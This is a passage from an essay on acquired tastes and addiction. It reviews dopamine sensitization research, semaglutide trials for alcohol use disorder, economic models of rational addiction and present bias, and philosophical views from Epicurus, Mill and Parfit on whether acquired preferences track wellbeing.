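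George Koob and others who see withdrawal as central to addiction think that sensitization may matter early on and matter less later. Some researchers also find fewer dopamine receptors of one type in addicted people, which suggests an underactive dopamine system rather than an oversensitive one. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could have caused the loss, and that these people's brains often still react strongly to pictures or other reminders of the drug. When a study finds a weak dopamine response, they suggest that the laboratory doesn't remind people of taking drugs. They also think that tolerance can hide sensitization for several weeks after heavy use. These replies are reasonable, but together they make the sensitization theory hard to refute with a single negative scan. The clearest test is whether a strong response to drug cues returns within weeks of stopping and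 then lasts for years.

Most experiments on sensitization used rodents, but there is some direct evidence from people. For example, *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation on decision-making in substance dependence* cites a human study in which a dose of amphetamine released more dopamine after repeated use.

Opium, Burke's favourite example, is a harder case. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) answer yes, but acknowledge that other researchers think opioid use doesn't require the dopamine system at all. In the 2024 review they argue that opioids raise dopamine indirectly, by suppressing the cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons, though they concede that some opioids may do this much more than others.

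Researchers have also long disagreed about whether addicts are compelled at all, since addicts respond to incentives and many quit by their thirties or forties. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to severe hunger, since a starving man may refuse food ten times and still be under a pressure that most people never face. They don't claim that every user is under such pressure, and estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted.

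The two theories are compatible, because withdrawal may itself make drug cues more tempting. But they differ on what the regular user gets for her £5. If she is ending withdrawal, she is buying a real improvement in how she feels, whereas if sensitized wanting drives her purchase, she may pay the same amount and feel hardly any better.

### Drugs that reduce craving

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates the gut hormone GLP-1 and reduces appetite. Some patients who took it for diabetes or obesity found they had also lost interest in alcohol. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues tested this in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025) by giving 48 adults weekly injections of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. None of them was seeking treatment or trying to drink less.

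People given semaglutide had a larger drop in craving than people given a placebo, and they drank less on the days when they drank. But they didn't drink on fewer days, and their average consumption across all days was not significantly lower.

The researchers also offered people their favourite drink in a laboratory, before treatment and again after about eight weeks. They paid people to wait for up to 50 minutes, then let them drink for two hours. The semaglutide group drank less, although only 25 people provided complete data, partly because some chose not to drink. Semaglutide made no detectable difference to whether people drank or how long they waited. A drug that reduced the desire for alcohol should have made waiting easier. The results fit better with a drug that makes people stop sooner once they have started, though with so few people the trial could have missed an effect on waiting.

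*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 108 people who were obese and did want treatment. They had weekly injections at a higher dose for 26 weeks, and all could also have cognitive behavioural therapy, according to MIMS's *Semaglutide may be beneficial to individuals with alcohol use disorder, obesity* (2026). The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 with placebo, according to HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026). So the drug added about 15 points to the large improvement seen with placebo. Side effects, mostly in the gut, were more common with semaglutide, so some patients may have guessed which injection they were getting.

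A trial of semaglutide tablets had more mixed results. Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) reports that the trial missed its main target and that participants drank as often as before, though they had fewer heavy drinking days. A Turkish newspaper report, Yeni Akit's *Zayıflama iğneleri fazla yağların önüne geçmek için kullanılıyordu*, adds that the 50 participants' craving did not fall significantly in the laboratory but did fall in their daily lives. Laboratories may be poor places to measure craving. Robinson and Berridge write that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over.

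The results for exenatide, an older drug of the same type, are a reason not to rely on brain scans. The editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* notes that exenatide reduced the brain's reaction to pictures and other reminders of alcohol but did not improve the trial's main measure of drinking. Only 58 of the 127 patients completed that trial, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*, so it may have missed a real benefit. A much larger semaglutide trial should help. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, VA (2026), planned to start recruiting more than 600 veterans for it in August 2026.

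### Does the drug remove a want or add something new?

Öz (2026), in *Ozempic-Like Drugs Could Have a Surprising Effect on Alcohol Cravings*, describes the experience as ordering a drink you would normally enjoy and then barely wanting to touch it. Several different changes would feel like this, so the experience alone doesn't show that the drug has removed an acquired want and left the drinker as she was before she started drinking.

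Semaglutide might reduce her wanting but not her liking, so that she would still enjoy the wine if someone handed it to her. It might instead make the wine less pleasant. Manassa Hany, an addiction psychiatrist interviewed for HealthDay's *Ozempic Can Curb Cravings in Alcohol Use Disorder, Landmark Trial Finds* (2026), suggested that the drug may act in the brain to reduce craving, and that patients then get less pleasure from alcohol and so drink less. He also mentioned that the drug slows stomach emptying. Neither a count of heavy drinking days nor a craving questionnaire can separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by asking people to rate how much they enjoy each sip as well as how much they crave alcohol.

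The drug might also make her feel sick, so that she learns to dislike wine as Locke's man learned to dislike honey. This dislike would be a new disposition. It should be strongest for whatever she drank while nauseous, and it should last for some time after the injections stop. The evidence so far is mildly against this explanation, because people with a learned disgust for alcohol would presumably drink on fewer days, and Hendershot and colleagues' volunteers did not.

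If the drug only suppresses the old want, craving should return soon after treatment ends. AJMC (2026) reports that the Lancet trial by Klausen and colleagues collected no data on drinking after it finished. Even a quick return would be slightly ambiguous, since a former drinker who walks past the same pub every evening could learn the want again.

Semaglutide may also not be specific to acquired wants. It reduces appetite for food, which is a natural want, and among the 13 smokers in Hendershot and colleagues' trial, those given semaglutide cut down on smoking more than those given placebo. A drug that only reversed the effects of drinking would not reduce hunger. Semaglutide seems to reduce several wants, whatever their origin, including the want for alcohol.

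On the definitions used here, the resulting indifference to wine is acquired, because it depends on a drug effect. It may feel the same as her indifference at fifteen, before her first glass, but it has a different cause. Whether she sees it as a cure or an intrusion probably depends on what she wanted beforehand. Klausen and colleagues' patients had sought help for a craving they wanted to lose, whereas Hendershot and colleagues' volunteers had less craving even though they had not been trying to drink less.

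## How economists model acquired tastes

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose and pay. But a regular drug user would pay more for a dose than a novice and enjoy it less, which seems to show that this inference can fail once a taste is acquired. Stigler and Becker (1977) defended the usual approach in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* by denying that experience changes tastes. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". In their model, experience instead builds up or runs down a stock of *consumption capital*, which changes how much a person gets out of the same purchase.

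### Music and heroin

On this account, people want concerts or heroin only as a means to music appreciation or euphoria, which they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of listening to music gives a beginner one unit of appreciation, and that after a year of practice it gives her two. If she values an hour of her time at £10, the price of a unit has fallen from £10 to £5. She listens more for the same reason she would buy more of anything at half price. Her skill is like the skill of Burke's man who learned to see more in a sculpture.

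With heroin, each dose reduces the stock. A unit of euphoria that once took one dose now takes two, which is how economists describe tolerance. If the user cuts back from ten units of euphoria to eight, he needs sixteen doses instead of ten, so he takes more heroin for less euphoria. Stigler and Becker concluded that heroin is addictive *because* demand for euphoria responds so little to its price, whereas most people would say that demand responds so little because heroin is addictive.

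According to an opinion piece in Mises Daily, which a free-market institute publishes, Stigler and Becker simply defined changes in taste out of existence. The objection is largely fair. If a woman comes to enjoy coffee, we can say that her taste has changed or that she has become better at enjoying it, and her purchases will be the same either way. Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by whether it led to useful predictions.

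Becker (1996) later applied the idea more widely in *Accounting for Tastes*, adding a second stock for social influences such as peer pressure. This addition would at least let the theory cover the village children who learned to like chilli from their families.

### The stock of past consumption

The standard version of the theory comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They wrote it in continuous time and with a second good, but the main idea fits in two expressions:

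u(c, S)

S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + c(t)

Here *u* is the person's utility, or wellbeing, in one period, *c* is how much of the good she consumes, and *S* is her stock of past consumption. The letter *t* numbers the periods, and δ is the share of the stock that wears off in each.

If δ is 0.5 and she starts with a stock of zero, drinking one cup of coffee each period raises her stock to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. At 2, she would lose one unit each period and add one, so the stock would stop growing. If she gives up coffee, the stock halves every period. This ceiling depends on how much she drinks, whereas the ceiling in the learning rule for flavours depended on the drink's after-effect.

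In this version, the stock always grows with use. A larger stock of music raises the consumer's utility, which makes music a "beneficial" addiction in the model's terms, while a larger stock of heroin lowers her utility.

A stock that lowers her utility can still raise the benefit of the next dose, as regular use did in the opponent-process example. Economists write this second effect as u_cS, the amount by which one more unit of stock raises the benefit of consuming a little more.

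Someone who looks ahead will also notice that the next dose adds to a stock that is already hurting her. Whether she takes more depends on which consideration is stronger. If past use raises her present demand, economists say there is *adjacent complementarity*, and Becker and Murphy made this their definition of potential addiction. If we leave out effects on earnings, their condition is:

(σ + 2δ) × u_cS > −u_SS

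Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future. The term u_SS is negative, and its size measures how quickly the effect of the stock gets worse as the stock grows.

Suppose that u_cS is 2, u_SS is −1 and σ is 0.05. If δ is 0.5, the left side is 2.1 and the right side is 1, so the good is addictive for her. If δ is 0.1, the left side falls to 0.5 and the good is not addictive. The drug whose effects wear off faster is more addictive because lasting damage gives a person who looks ahead more reason to hold back. If δ stays at 0.1 but σ is 0.5, the left side is 1.4, so a more impatient person could become addicted to a drug that the more patient person would resist.

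### Why strong addictions end abruptly

When the complementarity is strong enough, a steady habit becomes unstable. Suppose δ is 0.5 again and a smoker's consumption follows the rule c = 0.6S − 0.2. If his stock is 2, he smokes 1 unit a period and his stock stays at 2. If it is 2.2, he smokes 1.12 units, and his stock rises to 2.22 and then to about 2.24. If it is 1.8, his stock falls to 1.78 and then to about 1.76, and he eventually stops smoking. In both cases, the gap between his stock and 2 grows by 10% each period.

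Becker and Murphy used this instability to explain why people tend to smoke a lot or not at all, and why those with strong addictions give up all at once. The instability also means that a temporary shock can have a permanent effect. A soldier under great stress may take enough heroin to push his stock past the tipping point and remain addicted after the stress ends.

They also predicted that a lasting price rise would reduce addicts' consumption more in the long run than at first, because consuming less in one period weakens the habit that drives demand in the next. This rather undermines Stigler and Becker's earlier claim that a tax on a harmful addictive good would mostly take money from addicts without reducing their use much.

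### Why an acquired taste would be as good a guide as any other

If underlying tastes never change, an acquired taste is as good a guide to what benefits a person as a natural one. The coffee drinker and the child eating sugar would both be doing as well as they can by the same tastes, given their stocks and the prices they face.

Stigler and Becker called heroin addiction harmful, but wrote that a user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than he would be if someone stopped him from using it. By "harmful" they meant only that use today makes euphoria more costly later, and they denied that this made the habit unwise.

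Critics replied that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy answered that many took up the drug because a death or a divorce had already made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. That answer doesn't cover addicts whose misery comes from the drug itself. The theory implies that they accepted later misery in exchange for earlier pleasure, much as a borrower spends now and repays later, so their misery today doesn't prove that they made a mistake.

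Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction is coherent, but it requires foresight that a fifteen-year-old with his first cigarette probably doesn't have. It also counts people as rational however heavily they discount the future. Becker and Murphy asked whether someone who largely ignores the consequences of his actions deserves to be called rational. The theory gives acquired and natural tastes equal standing by assuming a fixed utility function, so data on purchases can't be evidence that the two are equal.

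### Smokers who look ahead and still don't quit

The assumption that people look ahead can at least be tested. If smokers do, they should cut down as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more, because a smaller habit will then be cheaper to keep up. Early studies found that smoking fell in the year before a price rise. But in 2001 Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, pointed out that American states had enacted only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes a full year ahead, so smokers could hardly have known a year in advance that prices would rise.

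Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi looked instead at the months after a tax rise was enacted but before it took effect. Cigarette sales rose because people stocked up. In California, they went from 6.68 packs a head in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before a tax rise, and then fell back to about 6. To measure smoking itself, the researchers used birth certificates, which record how much the mother smokes. A tax rise that would increase the price by 10 per cent reduced these women's smoking by about 1.8 per cent before it took effect.

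Pregnant women are not typical smokers, but this is good evidence that some smokers look ahead. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990), which tested the theory using a national survey of American adults, found more short-sighted behaviour among younger and less educated smokers.

However, people can look ahead and still fail to do what they planned. Gruber and Köszegi kept Becker and Murphy's stock but added *present bias*, an extra weight on whatever happens now. Suppose a month of smoking gives a man pleasure worth 10 and does later harm worth 10.5. If he counts everything after this month at 90 per cent of its value, the harm comes to 9.45, so he smokes. When he thinks about next month, he discounts both the pleasure, to 9, and the harm, to 9.45, so he plans to quit. But when next month arrives, the pleasure is worth 10 again, so he smokes.

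Many smokers do seem to be like this. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue. In one experiment, some smokers tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette over their daily limit, which would make little sense if they could rely on themselves to follow their plans.

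If present bias is common, a smoker's purchases don't reliably show what is good for him, and a tax could benefit him. Gruber and Köszegi valued a year of a smoker's life at about $99,000 and assumed that smoking shortens his life by 6.1 years, which works out to $30.45 of harm to himself per pack. Even with the mild bias in the example, they calculated that the best tax would be at least a dollar a pack higher than one based only on harm to other people.

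That figure depends on using the smoker's long-run plan as the standard, rather than what he wants when he lights up. They also conceded that they had not proved smokers are present-biased, because both theories predict nearly the same response to prices. The same sales data therefore fit both a smoker who needs no protection from himself and one who would benefit from a substantial tax.

### Cue-triggered mistakes

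A present-biased smoker still gets what he most wants at that moment, but Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, proposed that addicts' drug use is often a mistake. Past drug use sensitizes them to cues, such as a familiar street corner, that trigger use they don't want. This is close to the idea that people can come to want something more without liking it more.

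An earlier version, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel 2002), describes two modes. In the cold mode, a person weighs all the consequences, including the chance of losing control later. In the hot mode, he takes the drug regardless of his preferences, and past use makes this mode more likely. On this account, only the choices he makes in the cold mode are evidence about his welfare.

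*From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel 2005), an account for general readers, cites figures showing that 70 per cent of American smokers in 2000 wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7 per cent managed more than three months. Many relapse after the worst of withdrawal, when their stock of past consumption should be pulling them less. Soldiers addicted to heroin in Vietnam relapsed much less often once they were home than other young addicts, plausibly because they had left the cues behind. But they had also left the stress behind, which Becker and Murphy's model could use to explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

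One of their objections is weaker. They argued that Becker and Murphy were wrong to assume that past use raises the benefit of the next dose, because users report less pleasure over time. But those users may still gain more from each dose, as in the opponent-process example.

The practical disagreement is about taxes. Someone in the hot mode will buy the drug at almost any price, so a tax may only make him poorer. Bernheim and Rangel therefore think such taxes can do more harm than good, and put more weight on limiting advertising and helping people control themselves.

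Their theory needs a way to tell which mode produced a purchase. Some drinkers take disulfiram, a drug that makes alcohol cause an unpleasant reaction, to spoil an option they expect to choose against their own judgement. This is a better sign than regret the next morning, since people also regret things they chose coolly.

Smith and Tasnádi (2005) argue in *A Theory of Natural Addiction* that the biology of opiates supports both adjacent complementarity and a role for cues and self-control.

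### Ketchup, rice and smartphones

People who move house are a good test of how long ordinary habits last, because they face the same shops and prices as their new neighbours. In a 2012 paper, Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow studied American households that had moved between states. About 60 per cent of the gap between the old and new states' brand choices closed at once, but half of the remainder was still there more than twenty years later. If a brand of ketchup has 60 per cent of sales in the old state and 40 per cent in the new one, movers would buy it 48 per cent of the time at first and still about 44 per cent of the time two decades later. Such slow change is plausible if each bottle of the old brand adds to the stock of past consumption. Bronnenberg and his colleagues estimated that past experience explains about 40 per cent of the differences in brand shares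 between places.

A lasting preference for one ketchup over another costs almost nothing, but other food habits can be expensive. David Atkin found that people who move between Indian states keep their home state's tastes in food and get fewer calories per rupee than their neighbours. The worst-affected migrants would consume about 7 per cent more calories if they had their neighbours' preferences. On Stigler and Becker's view, the familiar food must be worth the lost calories to whoever chooses it. That is believable for a comfortable family, but much less so for an underfed child whose parents choose the food.

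Neither study of migrants can distinguish a habit from a failure of self-control. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song designed an experiment to separate the two, with about 2,000 American smartphone users. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, they paid some people to use these apps less, and use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, as we'd expect if use builds a stock. But people who knew in advance that the payments were coming cut down very little beforehand, unlike the pregnant smokers facing a tax rise. Perhaps they didn't think of their phones as habit-forming.

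To test self-control, the researchers gave other people a tool for limiting their own future use. It reduced use by about 16 per cent, although people were neither required nor paid to set limits. Someone who expects to follow her own plan doesn't need such a tool.

Their model attributes 31 per cent of the use of these apps to self-control problems. The estimate assumes that what people want in advance is what they really want, much as Gruber and Köszegi did with smokers. The other 69 per cent does not necessarily do people any good, because the model counts any use that someone planned and still wants as a benefit to that person.

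## Whether an acquired preference is worth less than a natural one

Sales data can't show whether a smoker's acquired taste is as good a guide to his interests as a child's taste for sugar, so philosophers have argued about value directly. Some give natural preferences more authority, and others think a preference's origin makes no difference. A compromise is that origin doesn't affect how good a thing is but does affect how much we learn from someone's liking it.

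### Does nature give a preference authority?

Burke's common standard is less useful here than it seems, because we can use it to predict what other people will enjoy, but not to show that those things are good for them. Two much earlier philosophers did connect nature with living well.

Epicurus, in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, divided desires into natural and groundless ones. He thought some natural desires were necessary for happiness, bodily comfort or staying alive. In his *Principal Doctrines*, he blamed desires that are neither natural nor necessary on "illusory opinion". Some people, for example, pursue fame because they think it will make them safe from others. Their wish for safety is natural, but they may be wrong that fame will provide it.

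This contrast differs from the one between learned and unlearned preferences. Epicurus advised people to get used to a plain, cheap diet, which is enough for health and leaves them unafraid of bad luck. A man who follows this advice until he enjoys bread and water has acquired the kind of preference Epicurus recommended. A taste for coffee needn't involve any false opinion either, since the drinker may believe only that coffee is nice.

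Epicurus also said that a desire is unnecessary if leaving it unsatisfied causes no pain. This test may work for fame, but it fails for drugs such as tobacco. A heavy smoker who goes without tobacco is in real discomfort, so by this test his desire doesn't count as unnecessary, even though he had no need of tobacco before he started smoking.

Aristotle came closer to the modern contrast in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he distinguished things that are pleasant by nature from things that become pleasant through injury, habit or a bad original nature. His examples of habit include pulling out one's hair, biting one's nails and eating coal or earth. A pleasure that comes from a bad original nature is presumably unlearned, yet he didn't count it as natural. By "natural" he seems to have meant something like "proper to a healthy human being".

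Aristotle pointed out that things don't taste equally sweet to a feverish man and a healthy one, and he held that in all such matters the good man's view is correct. We can identify the feverish man by taking his temperature, without asking how things taste to him, but it is harder to identify the good man without looking at what he enjoys, especially since Aristotle treated people's pleasures as a sign of their character.

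Aristotle thought that habit can make people better as well as worse. A man can become brave by doing brave things, whereas a stone can't learn to rise even if someone throws it upwards ten thousand times. On his account, the virtues come to us neither by nature nor against it, since nature makes us able to acquire them and we develop them fully through habit. He also mentioned the view that nobody can have a musician's pleasure without being musical. If that is right, some pleasures worth having require practice.

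So neither philosopher supports the simple claim that unlearned preferences deserve more trust, and the claim is hard to believe anyway. Babies like sugar from birth and keep liking it even when it rots their teeth. They also dislike bitterness, and if they never got over that, they would refuse kale and many medicines. Nobody is born wanting to read, but many people who learned as children through years of fairly tedious practice later count reading among the best things in their lives.

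A defender of natural preferences could reply that a liking for sweetness served people well when the sweetest thing they could find was ripe fruit. That is probably true, but it means we should trust the liking because it matched what was good for them. Learned tastes can do that too, and natural tastes don't always do it.

### Mill on money and virtue

In *Utilitarianism*, the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that moral feelings are, in his view, acquired, but "not for that reason the less natural". He pointed out that people also have to learn to speak, build cities and farm, and that all of these are natural to human beings. Later in the book he wrote that a feeling's natural origin doesn't justify everything it prompts us to do.

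Mill's best example of an acquired preference is money. He thought that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people want it for what it buys. Some then come to want the money itself, and this desire can keep growing while they lose interest in the things they could buy. He thought the desire for virtue changes in the same way. People first value virtue because it leads to pleasure or protects them from pain, and later they value it for itself, as part of their happiness. Mill thought life would be poor without this kind of change, and he didn't see it as a corruption, because pleasures acquired this way can last longer than the primitive ones and even be more intense.

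If the love of money and the love of virtue arise in the same way, but one is much better than the other, their origin can't explain why. Mill thought the difference lay in their effects on other people, since the love of money may make a person harmful to his neighbours, while the love of virtue makes him a blessing to them. This is a good argument against ranking preferences by origin, but it doesn't settle whether the love of money is good for the miser himself.

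Mill was more or less committed to saying that it is, because he held that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same fact. The experiments on wanting and liking count against him, since they suggest that a miser could hoard more and more without enjoying it. Mill did allow that habit can make people pursue things they no longer desire. Although he had just defended acquired desires, he cautioned that a result of habit carries "no presumption of being intrinsically good".

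Mill also admitted that upbringing and social pressure can train moral feelings in almost any direction, including absurd and harmful ones. Callcut explains in *Mill, Sentimentalism and the Problem of Moral Authority* that this malleability was part of Mill's case that a revised morality could keep its authority. But if people can learn to feel bound by almost anything, the feeling of being bound is poor evidence that they are. Mill answered that wholly artificial associations dissolve when an educated person analyses them, and that his own morality would survive because it rests on a natural wish for unity with other people. This answer may work for moral feelings, but it doesn't apply to a taste for tobacco, because a smoker can know exactly how he came to like his pipe and enjoy it just as much.

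The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of treating the origin of a belief or preference as settling whether the belief is true or the preference is a good one to have. Someone commits it by dismissing a woman's pleasure in coffee because she started drinking it to stay awake before exams. A woman who took up the piano as a girl to annoy her sister can still be right, at forty, that playing is the best part of her day.

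Origins can still matter. Suppose a man believes it is ten past four because he looked at the station clock, and then learns that the clock stopped last week. He no longer has a reason for his belief. But it may still be ten past four, and he would commit the genetic fallacy only if he concluded that it wasn't.

### Liking as evidence of value

A person's liking for something can be unreliable evidence that it is good for them. If a woman says she likes a drink, her report supports the claim that the drink is good for her only if she would be more likely to say she likes it when it is good for her than when it isn't.

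In an invented example, only 100 of 200 drinks would be good for a person overall, and she would report liking 80 of those and 20 of the others. A drink picked at random has a 50 per cent chance of being good for her. If she reports liking it, the chance rises to 80 per cent, because 80 of the 100 drinks she would report liking are good for her.

Now suppose every drink contains a habit-forming drug, and after a few weeks on each one she would report liking 90 of the drinks that are good for her and 85 of the others. Her report that she likes a drink then raises the chance that it is good for her from 50 per cent to only about 51, because 90 of the 175 drinks she likes are good for her. She is as honest as before and enjoys more of the drinks, but her report is almost worthless as evidence because she would very probably have said the same about a drink that did her no good.

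The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the drink is good for her ÷ chance of the report if it isn't)

In the ordinary case the last term is 80/20, or 4. With the drug it is 90/85, or about 1.06. How often she likes things matters only through its effect on this ratio.

Her dislike would be stronger evidence than her liking. If she drinks one of the drugged drinks for weeks and still can't stand it, the chance that it is good for her falls from 50 to 40 per cent, because only 10 of the 25 drugged drinks she would still dislike are good for her.

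A manufacturer can make up for weak reports by collecting many of them, but when the percentages differ so little, he needs to know them very accurately. Suppose that a drink is good either for everyone or for no one, and that 25 people independently say they like it. The ratio of 1.06 then applies 25 times, and the chance that the drink is good rises to about 81 per cent. But if the true figures were 85 per cent for the good drinks and 90 for the others, the same reports should lower the chance to about 19 per cent. Nobody has measured figures like these for coffee or tobacco, so reports from thousands of contented smokers prove very little.

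The argument applies to natural preferences as well as acquired ones. A child in a sweetshop will like nearly everything, whether or not it is good for him, so his natural liking for sweetness is about as uninformative as a drug user's report. An acquired liking that grows only when a thing does people good would be better evidence. A liking is good evidence to the extent that the process that produced it depends on whether the thing is good for the person.

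Mill seems right on two points. First, if enjoyment is itself good for people, the smoker's pleasure in his pipe counts in favour of smoking, whatever produced that pleasure, and the probabilities apply only to whether smoking is good for him on the whole. Second, anyone with better evidence can ignore the origin of the liking. A doctor who has seen what tobacco does to lungs doesn't need to know how her patient came to enjoy smoking.

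### What if being preferred is all there is to value?

The probability argument works only if a person can prefer something that isn't good for her. Whether she can depends on what makes a life go well. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, sorted the answers into three groups. Hedonists say that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theorists say it is the one that best fulfils her desires. Objective list theorists say that some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for her whether or not she wants them. Hedonists and objective list theorists can easily accept that she might prefer something that isn't good for her, but desire-fulfilment theorists find this much harder to accept.

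In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue that people obviously don't always prefer what is in their own interest. A mother may go hungry so that her child can eat, and even people who are thinking of themselves can prefer what is worse for them because of false beliefs. Hausman and McPherson still think economists may use preferences as evidence of welfare when people are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. Sarch (2015) objects that no one has yet shown such preferences to be reliable enough, or even to be the best evidence we have. His objection seems especially strong for tastes produced by a drug, since the drug can make people like it without making them better judges of their interests.

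Someone who denies the gap will say that the percentages make no sense. If "good for her" means that she prefers it, then she prefers every drink that is good for her and none of the others, so the figures are 100 and 0. She could lie about her preference or express it badly, but anyone who knew her actual preference would know what is good for her. On this view, if she prefers tobacco with all its risks to no tobacco, then tobacco is good for her, however she came to prefer it.

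The simple version of this view has trouble with a woman who prefers a glass of water because she doesn't know it is poisoned. Its more careful defenders therefore count only the preferences people would have if they knew the facts. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* takes this approach, and holds that welfare consists in satisfying such preferences, rather than that satisfying them is just a sign of welfare.

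This revives the probability argument, because her current preference becomes evidence of what she would prefer if she were informed. The evidence might be poor if she took up smoking before she knew about lung cancer. But information doesn't remove a craving. If she knows all the facts and still prefers to smoke, the informed-preference theorist has no further reason to care where the preference came from. Critics also reply with cases like one Parfit takes from John Rawls, in which a man wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could do important mathematics instead. The theory implies that counting grass could be better for him, and Parfit thought many people would be unable to accept this.

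### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit also describes a case in which a drug causes the desire and everyone knows all the relevant facts. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning from then on with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. He promises you ample supplies, so you can always fulfil it in time. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

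Parfit calls a theory *Summative* if it adds up all of someone's desires about her own life or states of mind, counting each fulfilled desire as a positive number and each unfulfilled one as a negative number. Stronger desires get bigger numbers. Suppose that each morning's fulfilled craving counts as +5, and that your unfulfilled wish not to be an addict counts as −2 a day. You gain 3 points a day, or more than a thousand a year, so on a Summative theory Parfit benefits you by making you an addict. He found this implausible, and most people would probably turn the offer down.

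Parfit showed that the theory can't be repaired by ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and she would certainly prefer not to have that desire. If the theory ignored this desire, it would imply that great pain can't be bad for her.

Parfit preferred *Global* theories, which count only a person's preferences about her whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted and, once addicted, you would prefer to stop. You took the morning cravings into account when you formed those preferences, so a Global theorist doesn't count them again. Parfit supported this view by comparing fifty years of extremely good life with an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living. With enough days, the small satisfactions of the long life add up to more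 than those of the fifty years. Parfit still thought the fifty years better, and expected to prefer them whichever life he had.

Heathwood (2020), who sides with the Summative theorist, doubts that the drug case is possible as Parfit describes it. You strongly want the injection, you know you are having it, and you go on wanting it while it happens. He finds it hard to imagine that you would get no pleasure from it, and notes that on Parfit's own account an experience someone wants in this way *is* pleasant. But if the injection is pleasant and harmless, the case looks much like a friend introducing you to a food that you come to crave and can always get. Heathwood compares the injection to morning coffee. He suspects that the word "addiction" makes us assume something bad is going on.

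The research on wanting without liking gives Parfit some support, but less than it might seem to. The cocaine users who kept pressing the button couldn't feel the dose, so they don't meet Heathwood's condition that you know you are getting what you want. The rats that kept returning to a rod that shocked them presumably did feel the shock, but being drawn to the rod beforehand is different from wanting the shock to continue, and nobody could ask them whether they wanted it while it was happening.

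You would still wish you weren't addicted. Heathwood compares this to a person whose severe religious upbringing has left him with an aversion to innocent pleasures. It would be best for him to lose the aversion, but if he can't, Heathwood thinks he should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker frustration of acting against it. The example also shows that people can acquire preferences about a whole life, just as they acquire a taste for tobacco. A drug that made you crave an injection and also made you glad to be an addict would pass Parfit's test. So a Global theory can count addiction as bad for a reluctant addict, but not for a contented one.

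Being glad afterwards is weak evidence in other cases too. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. If he would be glad of his choice either way, his gladness can't show that he chose the better evening, because then each evening would be better than the other. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. People who grow up drinking coffee and people who grow up drinking tea are both glad they did, so we would have to compare how glad each group is.

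Heathwood tests this suggestion with a more extreme offer. A billionaire will move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with a career and friends you don't want, and you can never go back. He will also give you a pill that gradually makes you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You would end up with far more of what you wanted than if you stayed at home. If you judged the new life by your present desires, you would have grounds to refuse, but the same rule would also give people grounds to refuse most acquired tastes. It would imply that someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but would love it, is better off with her usual dull dinner.

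Heathwood therefore accepts that the new life would be better for him. He also says he wouldn't take it and that refusing doesn't seem irrational, though he leaves open what would make it rational. One natural reason would be that he doesn't trust desires that come from a pill to show what is good for him. But a desire theorist can't easily give this reason, because on his theory the new desires help determine what would be good for him in that life.

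## Tests for which acquired preferences to trust

Someone who refuses the billionaire's pill because he distrusts desires that come from pills should be able to say which desires he trusts. Philosophers have proposed several tests, though most did not have cases like coffee or opium in mind. The tests concern what the person has tried, what she knows, whether she is glad to have the preference, how she acquired it, and what reason she had to acquire it.

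### Experience of both sides

David Hume held in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that the standard of beauty is the joint verdict of good critics. Such critics have sound sense, delicate perception and practice with the art in question, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine, and one detects leather and the other iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

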